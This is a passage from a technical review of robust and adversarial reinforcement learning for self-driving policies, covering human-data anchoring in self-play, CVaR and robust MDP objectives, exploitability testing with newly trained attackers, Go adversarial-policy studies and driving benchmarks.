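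| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 6.1 |

Anchoring self-play to 30 minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but off-road events more than doubled, from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. Errors in the reconstructed human actions may again be partly responsible for that increase, since replaying those actions took the car off the road in 1.2 percent of cases. The share of trips that reached the goal without either failure barely changed, from 96.7 percent without the anchor to 96.8 percent with it.

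The remaining crashes were milder. Without an anchor, 23.3 percent of at-fault crashes changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injuries become much more likely. With an anchor, 2.0 percent did, or about one crash.

Slower driving probably explains part of this. The unanchored cars finished their trips in 3.8 seconds on average, and the anchored cars took 6.4. Discounting made it more rewarding to arrive early, and nothing in the reward discouraged speeding. A penalty for speeding or harsh acceleration might therefore have achieved some of the same improvement. GIGAFLOW used hand-set terms of this kind, but the experiment did not compare the anchored policy with one trained that way. The anchored policy still covered 99.8 percent of its route despite driving more slowly.

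The "thirty minutes" figure also excludes some of the human input. The roads, starting positions and goals used in self-play came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, and each goal was where a human driver ended up. With only ten such scenes, the anchored policy's at-fault rate was 14 percent.

Log replay stands in for human traffic here, but the replayed cars cannot react. Policies trained against replayed traffic had the lowest at-fault rates in log replay, 0.2 to 0.3 percent, but did worse than the anchored policies when copies of the same policy drove all the cars. A low rate in log replay can therefore partly reflect practice with traffic that never responds.

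The paper also tested the policies in the 200 scenes where the ego vehicle's path crossed the most other paths. In log replay, the 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9 to 2.6 percent, close to SMART's 2.7 percent. Among IDM cars, which do react, the 30-minute anchor reduced the rate only from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, and the three-hour anchor only to 3.6 percent. This smaller, less consistent benefit makes sense if the anchor mainly teaches a policy to fit in with human drivers, because IDM cars only partly follow human conventions.

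### Anchoring the driver or the adversary

CAT and ADV-0 also use a model of human driving, but they apply it to the adversary. This limits the attacks the driving policy faces, and the policy can still respond in ways no human would. Anchoring the driving policy to human data instead favors the workable ways of sharing a road that humans use, but it does not make the other cars more dangerous.

In the merge game, an anchor on the driver can steady training without weakening its defence. Suppose that people in the driver's position go behind nine times in ten, so $x=0.8$, and that the driver pays a penalty of $\tfrac{k}{2}(x-0.8)^2$ for departing from this. The adversary pays nothing. The adversary stops moving only at $x=0$, and the driver stops when

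$$y=k\,(x-0.8)$$

With $k=0.5$, small steps converge to $x=0$ and $y=-0.4$. The driver reaches its minimax strategy despite the pull towards human behaviour, and the adversary brakes 70 percent of the time. Above $k=1.25$, the adversary already brakes every time and cannot offset the pull any further, so the driver shifts towards human behaviour and becomes exploitable.

### Whether an anchor suppresses emergency manoeuvres

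Real emergencies differ from this game because the anchor, like the traffic priors on adversaries, comes from data that includes hardly any of them. Half an hour of ordinary driving is unlikely to contain a near miss.

The direction of the divergence strongly affects how much the policy is penalized for rare maneuvers. Suppose a hard swerve is the only way to avoid a crash, the human model gives it a probability of one in a million, and the policy chooses it 90 percent of the time. The divergence is about 2.3 with the human model first and about 12 with the policy first. As a rough guide, the penalty can be treated as a deduction from the reward. At a weight of 0.075, the penalty for a one-second swerve (ten steps) totals 1.7 points in the first case and 9 in the second. Avoiding the crash and reaching the goal earns 2 points more than crashing, so the swerve is worthwhile only under the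 human-first penalty, and only by about 0.3 points.

An anchor can also make training too easy. If all the copies keep their distance and give way, they seldom put one another in danger. The spiced self-play paper gives the rarity of difficult interactions in its training scenes as a likely reason for the higher collision rates in the hardest tests, but it did not measure whether the anchor makes such interactions rarer.

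Two methods from earlier sections restrain both sides, though neither does so in large-scale self-play. In asymmetric self-play, both the teacher and the student earn reward for realistic driving, but the researchers tested removing only the teacher's realism term.

The *World Models as Adversaries* experiment comes closer to an answer because it combined an adversary built from a traffic model with penalties on the planner. The penalties preserved ordinary driving with almost no loss of performance in hard scenes. However, the planner was already competent, and the penalties compared it with its own earlier behaviour rather than with a separate model of human drivers.

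The spiced self-play paper suggests three ways to achieve the combination but tests none of them. The first is a final stage of training on adversarial human data, in which the other road users do not respond to the policy. The others are to let the anchor drive some of the other cars, or to make some drivers blind to their neighbours, as GIGAFLOW does.

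## Risk-sensitive and distributionally robust training

Risk-sensitive and distributionally robust methods fall between training for the average return and training against the worst adversary. They give bad outcomes extra weight but limit how much. Some optimise the average over only the worst outcomes. Others let the traffic differ from a reference model by up to a fixed amount and train the policy on the worst traffic within that limit. Many of these methods need no second network, so they have no learned opponent that could cycle between strategies or specialise in unavoidable crashes.

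### The mean of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose a policy drives 100 episodes, of which 95 give a return of 1 and 5 end in a crash with a return of −10. The mean is 0.45 and the minimum is −10. The worst tenth is the 5 crashes and 5 of the successes, so the CVaR at level 0.1 is −4.5. At level 1, CVaR equals the mean, and as the level approaches 0, it approaches the minimum.

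The choice of measure can change which policy looks better. A slower policy that earned 0.3 in every episode would have a lower mean than this one, but a much higher CVaR.

### An adversary with a budget

CVaR can also be read as the result of a game. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, start from a known identity, which for a return $R$ is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}[\xi R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha},\;\;\mathbb{E}[\xi]=1$$

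An adversary chooses $\xi$, the factor by which it multiplies each outcome's probability. At $\alpha=0.1$, no factor may exceed ten. In the example, the adversary raises the probability of a crash from 5 to 50 percent, which leaves 50 percent for success, so the mean becomes $0.5\times(-10)+0.5\times1=-4.5$.

Chow and colleagues extend this to whole trajectories. Their adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors whose product along any trajectory may not exceed $1/\alpha$. Suppose a dangerous situation requires three unlikely events in a row, each with a probability of one in 100, so that it arises once in a million episodes. If $1/\alpha$ is ten, the adversary can make it arise once in 100,000 episodes. If the adversary could use a factor of ten at every step, it could make the situation arise once in 1,000.

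The budget partly protects the policy from adversaries that only force unavoidable crashes. In the junction example, the policy learns to wait when more than half of its attempts end in such a crash. At level 0.1, the adversary can raise that share at most tenfold, so the policy learns to wait only if more than 5 percent of attempts in the reference traffic already end that way.

But the same limit restricts what the policy can learn. A one-in-a-million event remains very rare. CVaR can only amplify dangers that the traffic model already produces, while a learned adversary can find new ones.

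CVaR is also harder to optimise than the mean. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that the usual step-by-step method of dynamic programming fails for it. The best action depends on how much of the budget is left, so Chow and colleagues add the current risk level to the state. If the adversary has a total factor of ten and uses a factor of five on the first event, a factor of two remains, and the risk level for the rest of the trip is 0.5.

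### Robust Markov decision processes

Distributionally robust training asks a policy to do well under every traffic model in a set around a reference model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the approach to work from 2005. In a robust Markov decision process, the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the transition probabilities that the policy should be ready for, and the objective is

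$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J(\pi,P)$$

Distributionally robust training uses the minimax objective with a set of probability distributions in place of the adversary's behaviours. For some sets, a formula can replace the learned adversary.

Two common sets limit how far a distribution $q$ over next states may depart from the reference distribution $\hat p$. A KL ball contains every $q$ with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\hat p)\le\rho$. A bounded-shift set, also called a total-variation set, contains every $q$ that differs from $\hat p$ by moving a probability of at most $e$ from some outcomes to others. *DR-SAC* (2025), a robust version of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, uses a KL ball. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) gives the worst average value within such a ball as

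$$\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{q}[V]=\max_{\eta\ge0}\Bigl(-\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\bigl[e^{-V/\eta}\bigr]-\eta\rho\Bigr)$$

Finding the worst traffic then requires searching for only a single number, $\eta$. The worst distribution multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{-V/\eta}$, the same kind of re-weighting that ADV-0 applies to its traffic prior.

A KL ball of any size excludes outcomes that have zero probability in the reference model. If that model is IDM, whose cars never leave their lane, training will not prepare the policy for a swerve. A bounded-shift set can include the swerve, but it can also include an unavoidable collision.

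The formula applies when the adversary may choose the probabilities separately for every state and action, a property called rectangularity. Chow and colleagues consider rectangular sets very conservative because they allow the worst case to occur at every step. Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

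The best policy may also need memory, as one of Grand-Clément's examples shows when adapted to the merge game. Suppose drivers in a city either all hold their speed or all brake, and the policy isn't told which. Without memory, it can average at most 0 in the worst case, by mixing the two manoeuvres. With memory, it still averages 0 on the first merge, but it then observes what the other car did and scores +1 on every later merge.

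### The merge game with a bounded adversary

In the merge game, ordinary drivers hold their speed 90 percent of the time. Let the adversary lower this share by at most $e$. A driver who always goes behind is then sure to average at least

$$2(0.9-e)-1=0.8-2e$$

while a driver who goes behind half the time averages 0 whatever the other car does. The table also gives the size of the KL ball that would allow the same change, which follows from the two-outcome formula in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026):

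$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=q\log\frac{q}{0.9}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.1},\qquad q=0.9-e$$

| Largest fall $e$ | Lowest share that hold | KL radius $\rho$ | "Always behind" guarantees | Best choice | Its average among ordinary drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 | 0.8 | Always behind | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.6 | Always behind | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.31 | 0.2 | Always behind | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0 | Either | 0.8 or 0 |
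| 0.5 | 40% | 0.75 | −0.2 | Half and half | 0 |

Up to $e=0.4$, robustness does not reduce performance in ordinary traffic, because the best manoeuvre does not change. Beyond that point, only the half-and-half mix avoids a loss, and performance in ordinary traffic drops as much as it would under minimax play. The switch is abrupt because the game has only two manoeuvres. A driver that could leave a little more room would probably adjust more gradually.

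The limit also affects convergence. When $e$ is below 0.4, going behind is the better manoeuvre whatever the adversary does. Small training steps therefore lead the driver to always go behind and the adversary to move to its limit, where both stop. Above 0.4, the adversary can again make going ahead the better choice, so the driver and adversary can cycle.

By contrast, no level of CVaR favours the half-and-half mix in this game. Among ordinary drivers, going behind loses one merge in ten and going ahead loses nine in ten, so sometimes going ahead only adds losses. A driver trained on CVaR can therefore always go behind and still have an exploitability of 1, because CVaR accounts for bad luck in the reference traffic but not for an opponent that learns the driver's habits.

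### Combining risk with an adversary

In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) added a measure of risk to RARL. Their driver had ten value estimates for each action, from ten branches of one network, and they took the variance between these estimates as the action's risk:

$$\hat Q_{\text{driver}}=Q-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Q),\qquad \hat Q_{\text{adversary}}=Q+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Q)$$

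With $\lambda=0.1$, the driver avoided actions with high variance across the estimates, and the adversary sought them out. This variance measures the network's uncertainty, whereas CVaR measures how bad the outcomes themselves can be.

Pan and colleagues trained a driver to take a car round a simulated racetrack using camera images. After every ten of the driver's steps, an adversary took over the car's controls for one step. They introduced the adversary only after 550,000 steps, because the driver never earned any reward when the adversary was present from the start.

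The table shows the average penalty per episode for crashing or getting stuck. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Undisturbed | Random disturbances | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten estimates, no disturbances | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random disturbances | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random disturbances and risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
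| Adversary and risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training with a risk term and random disturbances did better than training against an explicit adversary alone on an undisturbed track, and about as well under random disturbances, but its penalty under attack was twice as large. Combining the risk term with the adversary worked best in all three conditions. The evidence is limited because the figures are each method's best results and the adversary disturbed the car's controls rather than driving in traffic.

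### Training on the worst outcomes in traffic

A simple CVaR method at a level of 5 percent learns only from the worst 1 in 20 episodes and discards the rest, which leaves it little data. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a game where a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader picks a new action 20 times per episode and brakes hard with a probability of 0.2 percent each time, so about 4 percent of episodes contain an emergency stop. The simple method failed to learn a reasonable policy, and even its CVaR was lower than that of a policy trained to maximize the mean return. CeSoR, an improved method that changes how episodes are sampled during training, learned to keep a safer distance and to use the accelerator and brake less often.

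*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to driving at simulated junctions without traffic lights. The policy learns the distribution of returns as 32 quantiles and prefers actions whose lowest quarter of returns has a high mean. A safety filter then corrects actions that would bring the car too close to other cars. The filter is stricter when the policy's five value networks are less certain.

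The table compares this with SAC, a standard algorithm, and DSAC, a version of SAC that learns the distribution of returns. A violation is a collision or a broken traffic rule, and a frozen episode is one that times out because the car makes too little progress. All figures are percentages of episodes.

| Policy | Violations, usual traffic | Frozen, usual traffic | Violations, dense left turn | Frozen, dense left turn |
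|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.1 | 3.5 | 35.3 | 3.3 |
| DSAC | 14.6 | 4.6 | 21.6 | 7.1 |
| CVaR, no filter | 10.1 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 1.2 |
| CVaR and filter | 4.5 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 5.8 |

The CVaR policy without the filter had fewer violations than DSAC and froze less often, so its extra safety did not come from refusing to cross. Its success rate also varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points in usual traffic against 14.5 for DSAC. But part of the gain may come from its additional value networks, and the differences in violations are within the reported variation. With the filter, the car had even fewer violations but drove more slowly. When the filter's strictness did not depend on the policy's uncertainty, the car froze in more than 80 percent of episodes.

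This policy applies the same risk level at every step, whereas the budget in Chow and colleagues' method shrinks during the trip. The policy therefore may not have the best CVaR for the whole trip. The other cars followed a version of IDM that predicts collisions and gives way according to priority, so the results provide little evidence about how the policy would handle hostile traffic.

### Cost and stability beside co-training

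The *World Models as Adversaries* experiment uses a CVaR objective, which puts extra weight on the worse of two attacks. Nie and colleagues also compared four training schedules, reporting scores out of 100 on nuPlan and computation relative to their own method.

| Training | Computation | Runs completed | Hard scenes | Spread between runs | Random scenes, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
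| No adversary | 0.62 | 3 of 3 | 77.45 | 0.55 | 90.04 |
| Both models keep adapting | 2.35 | 2 of 3 | 78.30 | 1.65 | 89.30 |
| Both adapt at first, then frozen adversary | 1.45 | 3 of 3 | 79.30 | 0.85 | 90.20 |
| Adversary trained once, then frozen | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 80.05 | 0.40 | 90.71 |

Continued co-training varied the most between runs and was the only schedule that lowered the score on random scenes. The schedules differ in when the adversary learns, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of CVaR.

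In a separate test of the objective, Nie and colleagues trained on the average over the attacks instead. The planner's score for its worst simulated outcomes fell from 0.892 to 0.864, on a scale where normal driving scored about 0.98. Its score on random scenes hardly changed (90.60 against 90.71). The method still needed a learned adversary to produce the attacks.

### Choosing the risk level or the uncertainty set

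Most developers choose the level by trial. Li, Yu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1. Lower levels generally reduced violations, but at the lowest level the car treated normal situations as dangerous and froze, so they settled on 0.25. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) tests levels of 0.30 and 0.10. According to *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), existing methods usually fix the level or draw it at random during training, then adjust it at deployment by hand or from sensor signals. Zhang, Chang and colleagues instead train with many ways of weighting the quantiles and, at deployment, optimise against the least favourable one.

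Applying CVaR when the car chooses its path avoids retraining for each risk level. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) predicts several outcomes for every candidate path and ranks the paths by a score that includes the mean and the CVaR. With 20 predicted outcomes and a risk level of 0.1, the CVaR is the average of the worst two.

A fixed limit can also be wrong for part of training or part of a trip. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a fixed limit can make training unstable or the policy too conservative, so it adjusts the limit as training proceeds. On the road, *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) requires a larger safety margin when it is less clear what kind of driver the car faces. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) adjusts its uncertainty set to the confidence of the car's perception.

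A more principled choice is to build the set from data so that it contains the true probabilities with 95 percent confidence. Then, as Grand-Clément notes, the policy's worst-case return over the set is a lower bound on its true return with at least the same confidence. Suppose developers observe 100 merges and the other car holds its speed in 90. An approximate 95 percent lower bound on the true share is 85 percent, so $e$ is about 0.05 and always going behind guarantees a return of 0.7. With 1,000 merges and the same share, $e$ falls below 0.02.

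Both values are far below 0.4, the value at which the driver would have to change its behaviour. But they cover only the error from observing a limited number of merges. Drivers in another city may brake more often, and drivers who learn that the car always goes behind may start to exploit it. Observing more merges beforehand cannot show how large $e$ should be to allow for these differences in behaviour.

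## Testing a finished policy with newly trained adversaries

Training a new adversary against the finished policy is one way to find out what an opponent could do after learning the car's habits. The adversary from training cannot show this, because the policy spent its whole training adjusting to it. In the merge game, a driver retrained against a braking adversary gets a perfect score against it but remains as exploitable as before. Wei and colleagues say that alternating training keeps their CARRL policy from overfitting to fixed attack patterns, but checking this requires an attacker that played no part in the training.

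### What exploitability measures

For a finished driving policy $\pi$,

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v^*-\min_{\psi\in\Psi}J(\pi,\psi),\qquad v^*=\max_{\pi'}\min_{\psi\in\Psi}J(\pi',\psi)$$

Here $v^*$ is the value of the game, and the minimum is the policy's return against its best-responding adversary. In practice, a test finds an attacker $\hat\psi$ that may not be the best one. The policy's return against it, $J(\pi,\hat\psi)$, is at least as high as the minimum, so $v^*-J(\pi,\hat\psi)$ is a lower bound on the exploitability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues likewise treat the attackers they trained as giving a lower bound in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

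The merge game shows that testing with a weak attacker can be misleading. Suppose the driver always goes behind, and the tester's attacker starts out like an ordinary driver, holding its speed in 90 percent of merges. Each training step lowers this share by five percentage points. After five steps the driver still averages 0.3, which is above the game's value of 0, so a tester who stops there finds no exploitability. After 18 steps the attacker always brakes and the driver averages −1, so the true exploitability is 1.

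In Go, two equal players who take turns moving first each win half their games, so an adversary's win rate well above one half exposes a weakness. Nobody knows $v^*$ for traffic, so a driving test can report the lowest return found and compare policies, but it cannot measure exploitability. Regret does not measure it either. Against the braking attacker, the best reply earns +1 and the driver gets −1, so the regret is 2, twice the exploitability.

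The set $\Psi$ matters as much as the attacker. If $\Psi$ includes a ramming attack that defeats every policy equally, all policies have the same worst case and an exploitability of zero, so the test cannot show which one drives better.

### Designing the test

A sound test would go roughly as follows:

1. Freeze the policy in the form in which it would drive, including any safety filter.
2. Set the attackers' limits in advance. They should have the same traffic prior and the same number of attacking cars as in training. A crash counts only if an expert driver facing the same attacker avoids it and completes most of the route.
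3. Train new attackers against the frozen policy from several random seeds, some from scratch and some starting from the training adversary. State how much simulation and computation they used, and what they could observe of the policy.
4. Vary the type of attacker. Some should steer step by step, others should choose a whole path or the starting positions, and they should learn by different algorithms.
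5. Run the strongest attacker again in new episodes and report that result.

Several seeds are necessary because attack training often fails. If one run has a 30 percent chance of finding a weakness, five independent runs have an 83 percent chance of finding it at least once. Averaging the runs would hide a weakness that only one of them found.

The rerun in step 5 corrects for luck in picking the best attacker. If ten attackers each have a true crash rate of 10 percent, and the tester tries each in 100 episodes, the best of the ten will typically appear to cause a crash in about 15 percent of episodes.

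Learning to attack a strong policy is also hard, because an untrained attacker almost never succeeds against it. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their attackers first against early versions of the Go program and then against later ones that searched further ahead. Their attackers could run the program's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. An attacker that trains against a good driving policy will also rarely succeed at first.

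### What driving papers test

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* pairs two driving policies with two adversaries. One adversary uses the original path predictor, and the stronger one uses a predictor trained to produce harmful paths. The table gives the driver's average return.

| Driving policy | Weaker adversary | Stronger adversary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
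| Trained without updating the predictor | 41.03 | 39.01 | −4.9% |
| Trained with the full ADV-0 method | 44.60 | 43.47 | −2.5% |

The fully trained policy scored higher against both adversaries, and its score fell less when the attacks became stronger. The 1.13-point drop is about as large as the variation between training runs, so its size is uncertain.

Both adversaries choose their paths using the finished policy's own drive through each scene, so the attacks adapt to the policy to some extent. But neither adversary is a new best response to the policy, and the paper's test protocol doesn't describe training a new predictor against it. All the attacks in the paper's tests fix the attacking car's path in advance, so they are less varied than one might expect from their number.

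The return of 44.60 appears again in the paper's main results, beside the fully trained policy's crash rate of 28.9 percent under ADV-0 attacks. That crash rate therefore seems to have been measured against the weaker adversary.

Testers can also use attacks that would be too slow for training. Simulating every candidate path found more harmful attacks than the estimate did. It would take 3,200 simulations for 100 test scenes, a quarter of the number used in the paper to compare the two methods.

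A strong enough proof would make the search for attackers unnecessary. The ADV-0 paper proves that the return in real traffic is at least the return against the training adversary, minus

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and the divergence is between the adversary and the traffic prior. With $\gamma=0.99$ the fraction is 140. The paper reports a KL drift of 0.27 after two million steps, which would make the deduction about 73 times $V_{\max}$. A guarantee that loose rules nothing out. The divergence would have to fall below about 0.00005 before the deduction was even smaller than $V_{\max}$.

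Nie and colleagues set an attack budget of at most two attacking cars per scene. Within that budget, their adversary lowered the original planner's score by 4.15 points, from 75.86 to 71.71, and the fine-tuned planner's by 3.14, from 77.67 to 74.53. But the adversary had learned its attacks against the original planner, so part of the difference may be due to the attacks suiting that planner better. A fair comparison would require training a separate adversary against each planner with the same budget. Nie and colleagues also found that more aggressive searches for attacks disrupted the planner more but produced less realistic traffic, so a test should report how realistic an attack is as well as how strong it is.

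Whether a policy passes can depend on the attacker used to test it. In *VCAT*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024) froze a simulated driver and trained single attacking cars against it at three kinds of junction. They added two parts to PPO. The first is a network that estimates the driver's expected return, which helps the attacker recognise situations that are bad for the driver. The second is a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Unfamiliarity is measured by how poorly one network predicts the output of another with fixed random parameters, because its predictions are worse in situations it has rarely seen.

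The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the driver crashed.

| Attacker | Crossing without signals | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| PPO | 21.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| PPO with value estimate | 22.2 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| PPO with value estimate and curiosity | 83.4 | 23.8 | 46.0 |

In the left turn, the plain PPO attacker was hardly more dangerous than a randomly placed car. A tester who had only that attacker would have approved the driver, even though the curious attacker made it crash in almost half of all episodes.

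Cai and colleagues then froze the attackers, trained drivers against them, and tested some of these drivers against other types of attacker. One driver had trained against an attacker based on DDPG, another standard algorithm. At the crossing without signals, this driver crashed in 91.8 percent of episodes with the curious attacker, so its training had given it no protection there. The driver had little to learn from because the DDPG attacker had never learned to attack effectively at that crossing.

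The driver trained against the curious attacker did much better. Across the three junctions, it crashed in 1 to 3 percent of episodes with randomly placed cars and in 3 to 11 percent with attackers based on TD3. But Cai and colleagues do not report results against a newly trained curious attacker, their strongest kind. They also do not say whether the TD3 attackers trained against this driver or an earlier one, and they leave adaptive adversaries to future work.

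Ma and colleagues tested their finished policies against a newly trained adversary, but that adversary only disturbed the car's own controls. The result therefore does not show how a policy would perform against a new adversary in traffic.

### Attacks on simulated robots and Go programs

Research on games has tested finished policies this way more often. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against simulated humanoid robots that had learned zero-sum games by self-play. The attackers could often win by causing small changes in the robots' actions. But the robots performed below human level, so a more capable policy might have resisted the attacks.

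Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their first attacker beat it in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Training this attacker took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then blocked such passes and trained another attacker. This one led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then fail to defend it, and won 95.7 percent of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they found specific weaknesses in KataGo without learning to play Go well.

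In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against new attackers. The search column gives the number of positions the defended program examined per move. About 64 are enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | New attacker | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions added to training | Retrained from an earlier attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
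| Nine rounds of alternating training | Next attacker in the same series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network design | Retrained from an earlier attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

Alternating training is the closest counterpart to co-training. In each round, the program played 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With a modest amount of search, the final program lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against, so it would have passed any test that used only those attackers. The separately trained attacker then beat it in 81 percent of games, after training with less than 5 percent as much computation as the program had. This attacker learned to beat the program, when limited to 256 positions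 per move, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program.

The last two rows for alternating training also show that a weak attacker can make a program look more robust than it is. The separately trained attacker won almost no games when the program searched 4,096 positions, but another attacker won 42 percent of games against 16 times as much search. Some intermediate versions of the program had also looked more robust than the final one, but Tseng and colleagues think the attackers trained against those versions had got stuck.

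Every attacker in the alternating series set a variant of the same ring-shaped trap. Humans find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but the program's defence against one did not carry over reliably to the next. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many the program could train on. Training against a population of adversaries, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, is one way to widen the range of attacks a policy meets, and Tseng and colleagues suggest similar methods for Go.

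### What carries over to driving

The Go results are a strong reason to distrust a driving policy that has faced only its training adversary. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should favour the defender. The attacker has few legal moves, the program is far better than any human, and playing well on average need not conflict with playing well in the worst case. These advantages are all less clear in driving. The attackers also followed the rules of Go, so restricting adversaries to physically possible or legal driving will not by itself make a policy safe.

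However, the high win rates are a poor guide to how often a car would crash. Unlike a Go program, which has to beat its opponent, a car only has to arrive without a collision. It can often slow down early and leave room, which protects against many different attacks. KataGo's attackers also played very strangely, and a traffic prior would make comparably strange driving rare. How much this helps depends on how well the prior separates strange driving from dangerous human driving, and the prior is least reliable at making that distinction.

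A policy could fail the exploitability test and still drive safely among people, because ordinary traffic is closer to a fixed population than to an attacker that keeps learning. Most human drivers are not trying to cause a crash, and they do not practise against one particular car for millions of episodes. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack.

People can nevertheless learn a car's habits, especially when every car in a fleet runs the same policy. A driver who learns that these cars always give way can push in front of all of them. This driver wants to save time and would rather not crash, so the game is not zero-sum. The true minimum of $J$ over $\Psi$ would still be a lower bound on the policy's return, because it covers every behaviour in the set regardless of motive. But a search that rewards only crashes may never find this behaviour. Some of the test's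 attackers should therefore earn reward for their own progress, as Guo and colleagues' adjustable adversary does at its mild settings, and the test should count the delays they cause as well as the crashes.

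## Performance in ordinary human traffic

Tests against new attackers do not show how well a policy drives in ordinary human traffic. Researchers mostly study this in simulation, so their results depend on how the simulator represents human drivers.

### Substitutes for human drivers

Cars in log replay cannot react to the policy, so they can make it look better as well as worse. If the car behind slowed down when the recorded driver merged, it will slow down again in the replay and leave a gap, no matter how clumsily the policy merges.

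Learned traffic models such as SMART do react to the ego vehicle. Their reactions are predictions, however, and are least reliable in unusual situations.

Distelzweig and colleagues scored the realism of several kinds of traffic with Waymo's benchmark for simulated drivers. In highly interactive scenes, recorded traffic scored 0.80, SMART 0.74, the hand-written rule IDM 0.67, copies of a self-play policy 0.64 and random actions 0.41. By this measure, the self-play cars drove less like people than the IDM cars did.

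| Traffic | Human movements? | Reacts to the ego vehicle? | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | No | Yes, by following and braking | The policy copes with orderly traffic |
| Log replay | Yes | No | The policy fits around paths that people took |
| Learned model | Approximately | Yes, as the model predicts | The policy copes with likely human reactions |
| Near-accidents found in recordings | At the start of the scene | Depends on what controls the other cars | The policy copes with situations that were dangerous for a person |
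| Real roads | Yes | Yes | The policy drives well among people, as far as the mileage allows one to tell |

A good learned model is probably the best simulated option for judging how a policy negotiates with people, followed by log replay and then IDM. Good results in both log replay and a learned model are more convincing than a high score in one, because the two have different faults. The choice of simulated traffic can change the size of a result considerably. In the most interactive scenes, for example, anchoring self-play to 30 minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by almost half in log replay but by only about a quarter among IDM cars.

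### One policy in eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues released in May 2026, tests each planner in eight kinds of traffic. Three are IDM, SMART and log replay. A fourth consists of copies of a self-play policy rewarded for reaching the goal and penalized for colliding or leaving the road. The other four use a reward-conditioned self-play policy that drives cautiously, normally, aggressively or in a mixture of these styles.

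The benchmark has 1,000 random WOMD scenes and 1,000 highly interactive ones. The interactive scenes scored highest on a formula based partly on how many other paths crossed the ego vehicle's and how long the ego vehicle was within three seconds of a collision. Failed runs score zero. Half of a successful run's score depends on driving in the direction of the lane, 30 percent on staying near its centre and 20 percent on comfort.

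Distelzweig and colleagues trained the simple self-play policy for $10^{11}$ steps, or about 317 years of driving. The table gives scores out of 100 in the interactive scenes. PDM-Closed is a hand-written planner that compares 15 IDM-style plans and cannot change lanes.

| Planner | Among self-play copies | Among SMART cars | Among IDM cars | Among cautious cars | Replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
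| Self-play policy | 59.45 | 47.23 | 45.08 | 40.14 | 37.07 |
| SMART | 33.84 | 36.76 | 28.13 | 9.96 | 38.29 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.23 | 30.44 | 24.11 | 8.42 | 20.68 |
| IDM | 20.61 | 15.74 | 15.11 | 5.36 | 12.17 |

In the other three kinds of traffic, the self-play policy scored 46.47 among aggressive cars and 42.57 in both normal and mixed traffic. It did best among its own copies and worst in replayed human traffic, where it lost 38 percent of its score. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to the drivers it trained with.

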